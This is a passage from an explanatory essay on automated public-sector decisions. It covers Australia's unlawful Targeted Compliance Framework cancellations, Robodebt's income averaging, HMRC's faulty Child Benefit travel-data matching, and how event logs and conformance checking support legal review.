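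The business rules were also hard to check against the law. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), which DEWR commissioned, describes more than 370 rules without a consistent link to their legal basis. Rules about people's eligibility and compliance were mixed with rules that only kept the software running. Staff had to work backwards from the code and related records to find out how the system had decided a case. Deloitte did not give a legal opinion, and it reissued the report in September 2025 to correct faulty references. The report's main finding is still credible because DEWR acknowledged that it had not sufficiently translated the law and policy into the system.

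In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. A second error with the same effect followed. Together they affected 1,165 people before DEWR released corrections in August and September 2023. The corrections caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

### Ten months from warning to pause

External lawyers raised doubts about the cancellations in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations in July without a public announcement, received the final advice in September and briefed the Ombudsman in late November.

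DEWR kept cancelling payments until July, although by March the draft advice had treated the risk as highly certain. Job seekers therefore bore the consequences of DEWR's legal doubt. The Ombudsman did not say that DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, when the legal position was still unclear.

The Act that introduced the discretion also required the Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, but set no deadline. The framework was to be a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted it in 2022 and 2023, but postponed it after the Robodebt royal commission to wait for government-wide work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have issued the rules and revised them later, which would have given people some protection in the meantime.

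DEWR consulted on a new draft in September 2026. According to DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*, the department aims to bring the new framework into force in 2027, with a public monitoring register updated every year. Issuing the earlier draft on time might not have prevented the unlawful cancellations. DEWR had described that draft as mostly putting existing protections into law, and the error had gone undetected under those protections. To prevent the cancellations, the framework would have had to require someone to check the software against the amended Act.

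The next pause failed for a technical reason. Under section 42AM, people whose payments are suspended lose them altogether if they do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The Secretary paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, but the software cancelled 45 more people's payments between October and December. On 28 November, DEWR said publicly that payment cancellations "remain halted". Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reproduces DEWR's own statistics for the quarter, which include the 45 cancellations.

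### More invalid cancellations

DEWR found further faults as it examined other parts of the scheme. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* identifies two more groups of decisions:

- From December 2020 to December 2025, the software generally applied section 42AM cancellations too early. The Ombudsman explains that it counted 28 days from the notice of the original failure instead of the notice to reconnect, which cost people two days.
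- From 8 April 2022 to December 2025, officials may not have exercised discretion properly when they cancelled payments because people had refused work, left a job or lost one through misconduct. The starting date is the day the 2022 amendment took effect.

The first group could be very large. The Ombudsman's second report cites a September 2025 *Guardian* article about an analysis that found more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. The department replied in DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* that most people who did not reconnect had reported being in work three months later. That is relevant to how much money people lost, but it does not make an early cancellation valid.

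By July 2025, DEWR had paused all payment reductions and cancellations for failing mutual obligations. In December, the government announced funding for officials to consider each person's circumstances before imposing a penalty (DEWR, *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), Secretary Duggan promised to resume each provision only once he was satisfied that its software and decision-making would follow the law.

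Section 42AM cancellations and suspensions for refusing work resumed on 26 October 2026. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rest, including cancellations under section 42AF(2). The Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other groups that advise the department on the scheme objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. They said important questions remained unanswered, and noted that agencies had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning powers in one year before the pause.

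### Controlling changes in the law as well as the code

Software teams use change control, a procedure for proposing, testing and approving changes to a system. The Ombudsman's guide for agencies recommends testing from the legislation upwards each time an agency modifies a system, and monitoring the system throughout its life. Tests run only after modifications would have missed the section 42AF(2) error, because Parliament changed the law and DEWR did not update the code. An amendment to the law therefore has to trigger change control, even if everyone expects the software to stay the same.

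Deloitte recommends a register that traces rules to legislation and policy. Each entry could link one rule in the software to its legal provision, the tests that cover it and the person responsible for it. When a bill proposed to amend section 42AF(2), a search of the register would have found the rule that cancels a payment after a failure without an excuse. The person responsible would then have had to record whether the rule still followed from the new text, even if no change to processes was intended.

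The next step is to write tests from the amended text. Suppose Tom, a job seeker in the Penalty Zone, misses a 9 a.m. appointment and turns up at 3 p.m. It is his third failure in the zone, and the official finds no reasonable excuse.

| Event | Result under the amended Act | Result in the unchanged software |
|---|---|---|
| **Official records "no reasonable excuse"** | Payment continues while the official considers Tom's circumstances | Payment stops |
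| **Official decides not to cancel** | Payment continues | No such option |
| **Official decides to cancel** | Payment stops | Payment has already stopped |

The test fails at the first event. In the formula, Tom's case has *F* true, *E* false and *D* false, the only combination where the old and new conditions give different results. If the testers had chosen someone whose payment the official wanted to cancel and had checked only the final outcome, the software would have passed. The testers need two versions of Tom's case that differ only in the official's choice.

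Someone outside DEWR's policy team should derive the expected results from the Act, because that team would probably have entered "payment stops" for the first event. Even then, the test can't show that an official considers Tom's circumstances. A screen with "cancel" already selected would pass as long as the official could change it.

After the release, Tom's case should stay in the regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to check that they haven't broken something that worked. Deloitte found lapses in DEWR's regression testing. The 2023 corrections introduced an error that left people in the Penalty Zone after DEWR had removed a demerit. A saved test that removed a demerit and checked whether the person left the zone when they should could have caught the error before it led to wrong penalties.

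### Who approves a release, and which rules apply

A named person should approve each release after seeing the results of the legal tests, and should also sign any decision to leave the software unchanged after the law is amended. At DEWR, the policy team and the legal team were each relying on the other, and a signatory who needed written confirmation from both would have had a good chance of discovering this. Naming someone achieves little by itself, as Finland's tax administration learned when the country's Ombudsman rejected its "process owners". The signatory also needs enough time to examine the tests and the power to refuse a release.

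Amendments also take effect while cases are open. If Tom had missed his appointment on 6 April 2022 and an official had considered it on 11 April, the amending Act's transitional rules would determine whether the old or the new wording applied. The software therefore has to keep both versions of a rule, with the dates and types of case each applies to, and record which version it used in each decision. If a developer overwrites the old rule, the program may apply the new one to cases that the old law still governs.

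Keeping track of versions also makes mistakes easier to trace. An agency that finds a fault in one version can list every decision made with that version. Deloitte found that DEWR had no reliable version control, which made it harder for internal auditors to assess past decisions.

### Stopping one part of the system

Someone must also have the authority to stop an automated step before the lawyers are certain. DEWR's Secretary had that authority, but the department took almost ten months to decide. An agency could set the threshold for stopping in advance. For example, it could require a pause within days of receiving draft legal advice that casts serious doubt on a step that takes away someone's income, and resume the step if the final advice is that it is lawful.

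Deloitte estimated that known IT defects had affected 1,326 people over five years, an error rate below 0.01 per cent. It argued that this did not justify suspending the whole framework, which DEWR has a legal duty to deliver. The rate is weak support for that argument. The framework covers about 640,000 people, of whom 1,326 are roughly 0.2 per cent, so the lower figure seems to count each person again every month. It also leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations and any undetected errors.

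The argument about legal duty is stronger, because when a statute says that an agency "must" act, stopping may itself be unlawful. The agency may need express power from the legislature to suspend the step. The 2022 amendment removed this obstacle for section 42AF(2), since an official who "may" cancel a payment can also leave it in place.

Pausing that provision in March 2024 instead of July would also have been cheap. The agencies made about 36 of these cancellations a month, and each normally withheld four weeks' payment, which comes to between 50,000 and 60,000 dollars a month at 2025 rates. The earlier pause would therefore have cost the budget at most about a quarter of a million dollars, apart from any effect on how job seekers behaved. There were far more cancellations under section 42AM, so pausing those could have cost much more.

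A system that both pays and penalises people needs separate switches for the two. If Elena's city found a fault in how its program refuses applications, shutting down the whole program would also stop payments to tenants the fault had never affected. The city could instead keep paying existing allowances, let the program approve new claims and send any it would refuse to caseworkers. Some payments would be mistaken and some people would wait longer, but nobody would lose rent money because of a rule the city already doubted.

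A narrow pause can leave other harmful steps running. While both kinds of cancellation were officially paused, the framework still suspended about 195,000 people's payments in the last quarter of 2024. Staff also have to check that a pause takes effect. After the Secretary paused cancellations under section 42AM, there should have been none, so a daily count with an alert for any number above zero would have caught the first of the 45 that went through anyway.

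## Data matching and the burden of proof

Software can apply the current law correctly and still produce a wrong decision if its facts are wrong, as they were in Elena's case. She came across the error by chance when she applied, but other people encounter errors because an agency looks for discrepancies through data matching. This means comparing two sets of records about the same people, often from different agencies, to find entries that differ.

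### How a mismatch becomes a decision

Suppose Elena's city runs a match every spring on tenants who already receive the housing allowance. It might work like this:

1. The housing office sends the tax office a list of recipients, with their names, dates of birth and identity numbers.
2. Software finds each recipient in the tax register.
3. The software compares the two incomes and flags every tenant for whom they differ by more than 100 euros a month.
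4. The office writes to the flagged tenants and gives them a month to explain.
5. If a tenant does not show that the housing record is right, the office adopts the tax figure, stops the allowance and demands repayment.

After the third step, the office knows only that two records differ. Either could be wrong, and both could be right if they cover different months. The fifth step treats the record that is worse for the tenant as correct.

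The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An authority that wants money back ordinarily has to show that the person owes it. In this workflow, it has to show only a discrepancy, and the tenant has to disprove the debt. This leads to wrong decisions when the records measure different things, when a record is missing, or when people fail to reply for reasons unrelated to what they owe. It has happened on a large scale in Australia, Britain and the American state of Michigan.

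### How Robodebt's averaging invented debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's income figure covers a whole year. Robodebt, the debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method officials called income averaging.

Take a simplified case. Ruth earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing and correctly reporting nothing. Assume that she may earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and that each further dollar reduces her payment by 50 cents. Her earnings for the year are 13 × 1,200 = A$15,600, and averaging assigns 15,600 ÷ 26 = A$600 to every fortnight. For each fortnight on benefit, the software therefore calculates an overpayment of

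0.5 × (600 − 100) = A$250.

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$3,250, although Ruth owes nothing.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual earnings** | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| **Averaged earnings** | A$600 | A$600 |
| **True overpayment** | None, as she received no benefit | A$0 |
| **Overpayment under averaging** | None, as she received no benefit | A$250 |

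Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount all year. People who move between work and benefits rarely have steady earnings, so the method was least reliable for the group the department applied it to.

Averaging could also understate a debt. Suppose Ruth had claimed benefit during her 13 working fortnights and hidden her wages. If her full payment was at least A$550, the true overpayment would be 0.5 × (1,200 − 100) = A$550 a fortnight, or A$7,150 in total. Averaging would again produce A$3,250, so an honest claimant and a dishonest one would be billed the same wrong amount.

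### Robodebt from budget measure to royal commission

The department had matched its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The earlier system found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, but officials only had the staff to investigate roughly 20,000 of the most serious. According to the library record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The government forecast that it would save A$1.5 billion. By late 2016, an online system could issue about 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of cases officials had previously investigated in a year.

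People who received the notices had to do much of the work that automation saved the government. They could enter their earnings for each period online, and if they did not, the system averaged the tax figure. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, and some debts were older than the records the tax office asks Australians to keep. A former student might have needed payslips from a café that had since closed.

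*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended clearer letters, help with gathering evidence and a full evaluation before any expansion. It also wanted the department to warn people that averaged debts might be less accurate, but this advice left averaging in place. A Senate committee went further, finding a lack of procedural fairness at every stage and a conflict of interest, because the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their income.

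Tribunals also rejected income averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions against it while the scheme continued. In November 2019, the government faced a test case in the Federal Court and agreed to orders declaring that averaging tax data to calculate debts was unlawful. It promised to raise no more debts without evidence such as payslips. Robodebt's averaged debts had lacked a legal basis from the beginning, whereas the Targeted Compliance Framework's software had failed to keep up with a change in the law.

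The published totals vary because they count different things. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Not all of them paid, and The New Daily (2023) puts the amount recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government promised refunds on 470,000 debts, but one person could have several. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the broadest figure, more than 500,000 victims.

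The government settled a class action in November 2020 for a reported A$1.2 billion. The settlement the Federal Court approved the following June was worth about A$1.8 billion, including A$751 million in refunds and the cancellation of all remaining debts. The unlawful debts came to A$1.73 billion, so nearly all of that value was money the government should never have demanded, and little of it was compensation for distress. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence. By September 2019 the scheme had cost A$606 million and recovered A$785 million, but it did not pay for itself because the government refunded most of the money it had recovered.

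The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and from witnesses who described officials ignoring advice that the scheme might be unlawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to explain how such an unreliable method came into use. In her preface, she wrote that she was surprised by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

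The commission criticised the former minister, Scott Morrison, for misleading the cabinet. It also recommended investigations of individuals in a sealed chapter, which stayed secret for nearly two and a half years. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all of those investigations had ended by the time the chapter became public. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Morrison had relied on his department's advice. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. Officials were therefore held to account for Robodebt to some extent, but years after people who received the notices had to answer for debts they did not owe.

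### Missing return journeys in Britain

In Britain, the trouble came from unrecorded journeys. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which generally goes only to people living in the United Kingdom. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

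Airlines supply most of these data before departure, so the data show who planned to travel. A record of a flight out with no record of a flight back could mean that a parent had emigrated, had come home by ferry or had never left. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes one woman who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, another who lost her payments over a trip to Norway that she never took, and a third who had returned to Belfast from Italy through Dublin.

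HMRC knew that the data had gaps, so before contacting anyone in its 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched the payroll tax system (PAYE) for signs that the person still worked in the country. They dropped 527 of 4,183 matches on this ground, suspended payments in the other 3,656 cases and asked for evidence of residence. HMRC eventually classed 2,245 of these claimants as ineligible. Even with the payroll check, 39 per cent of the people whose payments it suspended were entitled to them.

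The procedure changed before the full rollout in August 2025. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC judged the payroll check too difficult for their temporary replacements, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It also sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. The Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some parents received letters about holidays they had taken three years earlier.

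By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. It then brought back a simplified payroll check, which cleared 5,327 of them. HMRC had demanded bank statements and doctors' letters from these families even though its own records showed that they were working in the United Kingdom. It told the National Audit Office that none of this was automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment, but those staff were acting on a data match without the payroll check that could have shown it was wrong.

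HMRC's chief executive gave Parliament the latest count in a letter (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. So roughly 61 per cent of the completed enquiries had stopped payments to families entitled to them. HMRC restored and backdated those payments. By April it had also paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

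Other figures still circulate. In January, HMRC told MPs that it had resumed 17,048 payments (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). It later found recording errors and revised its figures, according to *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (Beyond the Vote, 2026). A National Audit Office summary gives "over 8000" eligible claimants, which appears to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared.

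The results were worst in Northern Ireland, where 744 of 826 families (90 per cent) were eligible. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably examined only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. That excuse is weak, because an error rate anywhere near 90 per cent would be obvious in 140 cases, or even in 30, if someone had looked at them separately, although the pilot's payroll check would have removed some of the mistakes first. Advice NI, a local charity that HMRC helps to fund, said it could have warned of the risk if HMRC had consulted it.

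### Silence as an admission

Someone who has not answered a letter may have emigrated, but may also have moved house, fallen ill or given up halfway through a form, and a database cannot show which. Every data-matching workflow needs a rule for these cases, and Robodebt's was to average the person's annual income across fortnights.

HMRC's rule was to end the benefit when a family did not respond. Dunton reports that at the end of 2025 about 5,600 enquiries remained open because the families had not answered letters or calls, and that HMRC treated them as having left the country. In the corrected figures that Marks gives, the number of ineligible families rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, as HMRC closed most of its outstanding cases. Much of the final total therefore probably consists of families who did not respond. Some of them had surely emigrated, since a letter to an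 old address would not reach them. The total then fell to 9,300 as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence, which shows that some had not emigrated.

During the pilot, HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, so its finding that 61 per cent of enquiries concerned ineligible claimants depends on both the accuracy of the match and the response rate. If a longer form had discouraged more people from replying, the match would have looked more accurate.

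Michigan's unemployment agency penalised claimants much more harshly for not replying. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared benefit claims with wages that employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a longer period, in this case a quarter. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she did not reply in time, MiDAS could find that she had committed fraud without an employee reviewing the case, and the penalty could reach four times the disputed amount. The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made on its own and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong.

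That rate is not directly comparable with HMRC's 61 per cent, because Michigan's review counted final findings of fraud, while HMRC's figure counts suspensions at the start of an enquiry. Some people in the Michigan cases may also still have been overpaid by mistake. The Michigan rate is so high partly because fraud requires intent, and neither a discrepancy in wages nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of intent.

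### The agencies' case for matching

Agencies have good reasons to match data. HMRC pays Child Benefit to 6.9 million families and may hear nothing from a family between a baby's birth and the child's sixteenth birthday. It estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of spending on the benefit, mostly because people had not reported a change in their circumstances. If a family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

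Without matching, HMRC would have to ask every family to confirm its eligibility regularly or accept the losses. It argued that troubling less than 1 per cent of recipients was better than troubling all of them. Matching also makes good use of scarce staff. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that 15 investigators ran the pilot, which the National Audit Office says prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments. HMRC expected the programme to save £14 for every £1 it spent, while the government usually requires £3. The auditors urged HMRC to keep trying new methods.

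The argument supports matching, but it does not justify suspending payments first. HMRC compares the 14,400 families with all 6.9 million recipients, which makes the harm look small, at about 0.2 per cent. For a family that has just lost its payments, the relevant figure is the 61 per cent. In its internal assessment, HMRC rated the risk of wrong flags as "remote" and "tolerable" and relied on appeals to correct them, although the pilot had cleared 46 per cent of the matches it investigated.

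The return on investment also excludes the hours families spent finding tickets and bank statements. HMRC dropped the early payroll check because of staff shortages, but families then did some of that work, and HMRC still handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout.

### What the state should have to prove

The easiest safeguard is to verify a match before acting on it, starting with whatever the agency can check itself. HMRC relaunched its programme in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. It also added ferry and rail journeys to the data and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Of about 650 new cases it had closed by late July, almost half concerned ineligible claimants, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. The share may still rise, because eligible families tend to respond first. In the first rollout it was 8 per cent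 in December and 41 per cent two months later. Even with better checks, data matching still flags many eligible families.

HMRC now keeps paying those families while it investigates. They have a month to reply before it suspends payments, and another month before it decides whether to end them. This costs relatively little. At 2026–27 rates, Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for one child and £44.95 for two. Paying all 9,300 ineligible families from the first rollout for another month would have cost roughly £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC puts the savings from that rollout at £60 million, and it could have tried to recover the extra payments.

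It is harder to say how far the burden of proof should stay with the state. Agencies can fairly object that a parent knows where she lives and HMRC does not, and that an absence is hard to prove. This is a good reason to let an agency ask questions and, after repeated attempts to reach someone, suspend a payment that depends on her continued eligibility. It is a much weaker reason to let the agency reclaim past payments. When an agency demands repayment, it claims that she was not entitled to particular sums in particular weeks, and it should have to prove this for each sum. The Senate committee took this view of Robodebt when it recommended that the department resume full responsibility for calculating debts from people's actual fortnightly earnings.

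Under that rule, if someone did not reply, the agency could send another letter, phone them or contact their employer, but it could never treat its estimate as a debt. It would have to abandon some genuine debts because it could not prove them, or because proving them would cost more than they were worth. The budget can absorb that loss, whereas a person wrongly charged A$3,250 may have no savings.

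An agency can discover much of this before it writes to anyone by testing the match on cases where it already knows the answer. The Australian department had years of closed investigations in which officials had established people's earnings for each fortnight. Running the averaging formula on those files would have shown how often it produced a debt that didn't exist. HMRC could have run its match on parents whose payroll records placed them in the United Kingdom throughout, and counted how many the travel data wrongly showed as abroad. It would have needed enough cases from Northern Ireland, and from other groups with unusual travel patterns, to examine each group separately.

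A pilot is evidence only for the procedure it tested. HMRC's pilot used experienced staff, a payroll check and one year of travel data, and the rollout had none of these. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff a programme as planned. In August 2025, that would have meant waiting for more experienced staff or opening only as many enquiries as the experienced staff available could check.

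## Records that allow a decision to be reviewed

Some people will dispute an agency's decisions, often months later, however well the agency tests its data and software. A tribunal then has to rely on the agency's records to find out what the agency knew and did when it made the decision.

### Why an explanation of the model is not enough

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts, which begins before any decision and continues after it. The process is reviewable if the agency keeps records that let others examine both a single decision and the process as a whole. They argue that explaining the model, a common way to make automated decisions accountable, often gives too little information to a regulator or anyone judging whether a decision was lawful. Such an explanation might list the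 facts that raised a person's risk score. Cobbe and Singh (2020) introduced the concept of reviewability in an earlier paper with the same title.

Elena's score of 0.81 illustrates the problem. A tribunal might learn from a good explanation that her two employers and her recent move raised the score. The explanation would not show who set the threshold at 0.70, whether anyone had tested the model on tenants who had just lost a job, or whether the caseworker could have released the payment. Any of these facts could determine whether the office acted lawfully.

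Cobbe and colleagues borrow their approach from administrative law, which has always had to review decisions by officials whose minds nobody can inspect. A court asks whether the official had the power to decide, heard the applicant and considered the relevant facts, and it answers largely from the file. It can ask the same questions of an office that uses software, provided the office has kept one. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) make the related point that an explanation describes how an algorithm reached a result, but not specifically whether anyone broke a rule in the process.

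The argument is strongest for courts and regulators. Elena may care more about a single sentence stating that the register shows 2,100 euros, because she can act on it immediately. But if the office disputes her account, she will need the file too.

The table applies the approach to Elena's city.

| Stage | Records to keep | What a tribunal could find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Commissioning** | Purpose, legal basis, impact assessments, contract with the supplier | Whether the city had the power to automate refusals |
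| **Building and testing** | Origin and age of the data, coded rules or trained model, test results | Whether anyone tested cases with an outdated income |
| **Deployment** | Thresholds and who approved them, instructions to staff | Why payments stop at a score of 0.70 |
| **Use** | Inputs, outputs, versions, each action by a person | Which income figure the program used, and whether anyone questioned it |
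| **Consequences** | Letters, payments, debts, complaints, corrections | Whether other tenants received the same wrong refusal |

The office has to create the records in the first three rows before Elena applies, and it can rarely reconstruct them later. In the Australian case, an explanation of the software could not have replaced the missing record of why Services Australia thought the 2022 amendment required no changes.

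### What an event log contains

Most of the records about use can go into an event log, a time-stamped list of the steps carried out in each case. According to Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, every event refers to a case and an activity, and most systems also record the time, the person or program that acted, and some further data. Legal review needs one more field, the version of the rule that applied. Elena's case might look like this:

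| Time | Activity | Actor | Data | Rule version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 June, 09:12** | Receive application | Elena | Stated income 1,500 euros, rent 700 euros | Form 2 |
| **2 June, 09:13** | Check income | Rules program | Register income 2,100 euros, as of February | Income rule 7 |
| **3 June, 15:40** | Decide | Caseworker 12 | Refused | Income rule 7 |

The entry "as of February" could win Elena's appeal, because it shows that the office used a figure from before she lost her second job. A simpler log might store only the result of the test, "over the limit", and the tribunal would have to trust the office about the figure and its date.

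A link to the tax register would not be enough either. If the tax office corrected Elena's record in July, a reviewer who followed the link in August would see the corrected figure of 1,500 euros and could not tell why she had been refused. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore want the agency to record the inputs and the state of the world at the time of the decision. If the software changes as it learns from new data, the reviewer also needs the version that made the decision.

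### Replaying a case against the model

The log also shows which steps are missing. Suppose the city's process model has four steps in a fixed order: receive the application, check income, notify the citizen of the evidence, and decide. Elena's log has no entry for the notification. Conformance checking compares an event log with a process model to find steps that someone skipped, added or carried out in the wrong order, which requires software when there are thousands of cases.

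Rozinat and van der Aalst describe a method called token replay. It treats the model as a board on which a token moves from one place to the next. Each step consumes a token from the place before it and produces one in the place after it. The software goes through the recorded events in order and forces each step to happen, even if the token it needs is not there. For Elena's case:

1. The software puts a token in the starting place (produced: 1).
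2. "Receive application" consumes it and produces another (consumed: 1, produced: 2).
3. "Check income" does the same (consumed: 2, produced: 3). The new token now waits in front of "notify the citizen".
4. "Decide" needs a token from the place after the notification, which is empty. The software supplies one and counts it as missing (missing: 1). The step then consumes it and produces a token in the final place (consumed: 3, produced: 4).
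5. The software removes the token from the final place (consumed: 4). The token in front of "notify the citizen" is still there (remaining: 1).

Fitness measures how well the case matches the model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

fitness = ½ (1 − missing/consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining/produced)
= ½ (1 − 1/4) + ½ (1 − 1/4) = 0.75.

The positions of the missing and remaining tokens also indicate that someone skipped the notification, which the score alone does not. The score would also be 0.75 if the office had notified Elena but forgotten to check her income, although skipping the notification denies her a hearing and skipping the income check might even help her. Skipping both steps would still leave one token missing and one remaining, and the score would fall only to 0.67.

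### What a high average can hide

For a whole log, the method adds up the tokens from all cases before calculating the score. Suppose the city handles 1,000 applications and follows all four steps in 950 of them. In the other 50, the register contradicts the form, and the city refuses the application without notifying the applicant. A complete case consumes and produces five tokens, and an incomplete one four, so the log has 950 × 5 + 50 × 4 = 4,950 tokens consumed and the same number produced. With 50 tokens missing and 50 remaining, fitness is 1 − 50/4,950, or about 0.99, even though none of the 50 applicants who needed the notice received it.

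In an invented insurance example from Rozinat and van der Aalst, the log fits the model with a score of 0.995, even though 51 cases lack a required consultation with an expert. Only the 252 high-value claims need that consultation, so the insurer skipped it in about one in five of them.

A perfect score can be just as misleading if the model is wrong. Comparing DEWR's log with its outdated business rules would have revealed no problem with the 985 unlawful cancellations.

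Researchers have largely moved from token replay to a method called alignment, although it is slow on large logs (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020, *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking and Process Enhancement*). Alignment finds the permitted sequence closest to what happened and assigns a penalty to each difference. The analyst sets the penalties and can make a missing notice count for more.

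The choice of penalties strongly affects the fitness score. Fitness is now 1 minus the ratio of the best match's penalty to the worst match's penalty, where the worst match is one in which no recorded event matches any required step. If every difference has a penalty of 1, Elena's case has a total penalty of 1 and the worst match has 7, for the four required steps and the three recorded events. Fitness is about 0.86. If the penalty for a missing notice is 10, her total rises to 10 and the worst match's to 16, so fitness drops to about 0.38. Her treatment is the same in both calculations, so a city could raise its published score by choosing lower penalties.

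An auditor would do better to count violations of each rule separately than to use the average. For the rule "No refusal without an earlier notice", the city would have 50 violations in 50 refusals. Danish agencies already use declarative models with rules written in this form.

### Permits and complaints in a Dutch town hall

Rozinat and van der Aalst tried their method on four processes at a Dutch town hall, three for complaints and one for building permits. A workflow system ran all four, so every case should have followed the model. Only one process, which handled 358 complaints, followed it in every case. In the permit process, 80 per cent of the 407 cases complied. The main cause of the deviations was a configuration error that let a step begin when only three of the four branches before it were ready. An administrator confirmed that the affected cases predated the correction.

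In another complaints process, only 51 per cent of 35 cases followed the process model. Staff needed to reopen finished cases or jump to other steps, which the system did not allow, so an administrator altered the cases "behind the back" of the system. These changes may well have helped the people who complained, but a reviewer who read only the process model would have thought the changes were impossible.

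### Nearly 150,000 Italian traffic fines

The best-known public log of administrative penalties comes from the local police of an Italian city. It contains 150,370 fines, 561,470 events and 11 types of activity, according to *Interest-Driven Discovery of Local Process Models* (2017). The police create a fine and, unless the driver pays at once, send a notice by post. The driver can then pay, or appeal to a judge or to the prefecture, the local office of the national government. If the driver does neither, the police add a penalty and eventually pass the debt to a collection agency.

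*Balanced multi-perspective checking of process conformance* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2015) examined 145,800 of these cases, from January 2000 to June 2012. Its model included deadlines as well as the order of steps. The police had 90 days to send the notice, and the driver had 60 days from receiving it to appeal. The paper compared the cases with the model using alignments, and set higher penalties for changing facts that are hard to dispute, such as the amount of a fine.

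Average fitness was 0.96, which they call very good. Yet 68,330 cases, or 47 per cent, deviated from the model at least once:

- **Late notices:** the delay before sending broke the 90-day limit in 46.8 per cent of cases.
- **Late appeals:** the limit of 60 days was exceeded in 18 per cent of cases for judges and 15.4 per cent for the prefecture.
- **Unpaid fines left open:** in 11,945 cases, nobody had paid in full or sent the fine for collection within a year.
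- **Unexpected codes:** about 2,900 of some 3,800 appeals sent to the prefecture carried a dismissal code that the model did not allow.

The appeal figures must be percentages of appealed cases, because 15 per cent of all fines would be more than 20,000 cases. The figure for late notices may likewise cover only fines that the police sent by post.

A late notice is the authority's fault, while a late appeal is normally the driver's and can cost him his appeal. Mannhardt and colleagues read both as signs that the authorities could not keep up, and recommended more police officers or outsourcing the printing and posting. For drivers, the legal effect of a late notice matters more. The Comune di Carbonia, a municipality in Sardinia, tells residents that the duty to pay lapses if the police did not stop the driver on the spot and miss the 90-day limit. Some drivers may therefore have paid fines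 they no longer owed.

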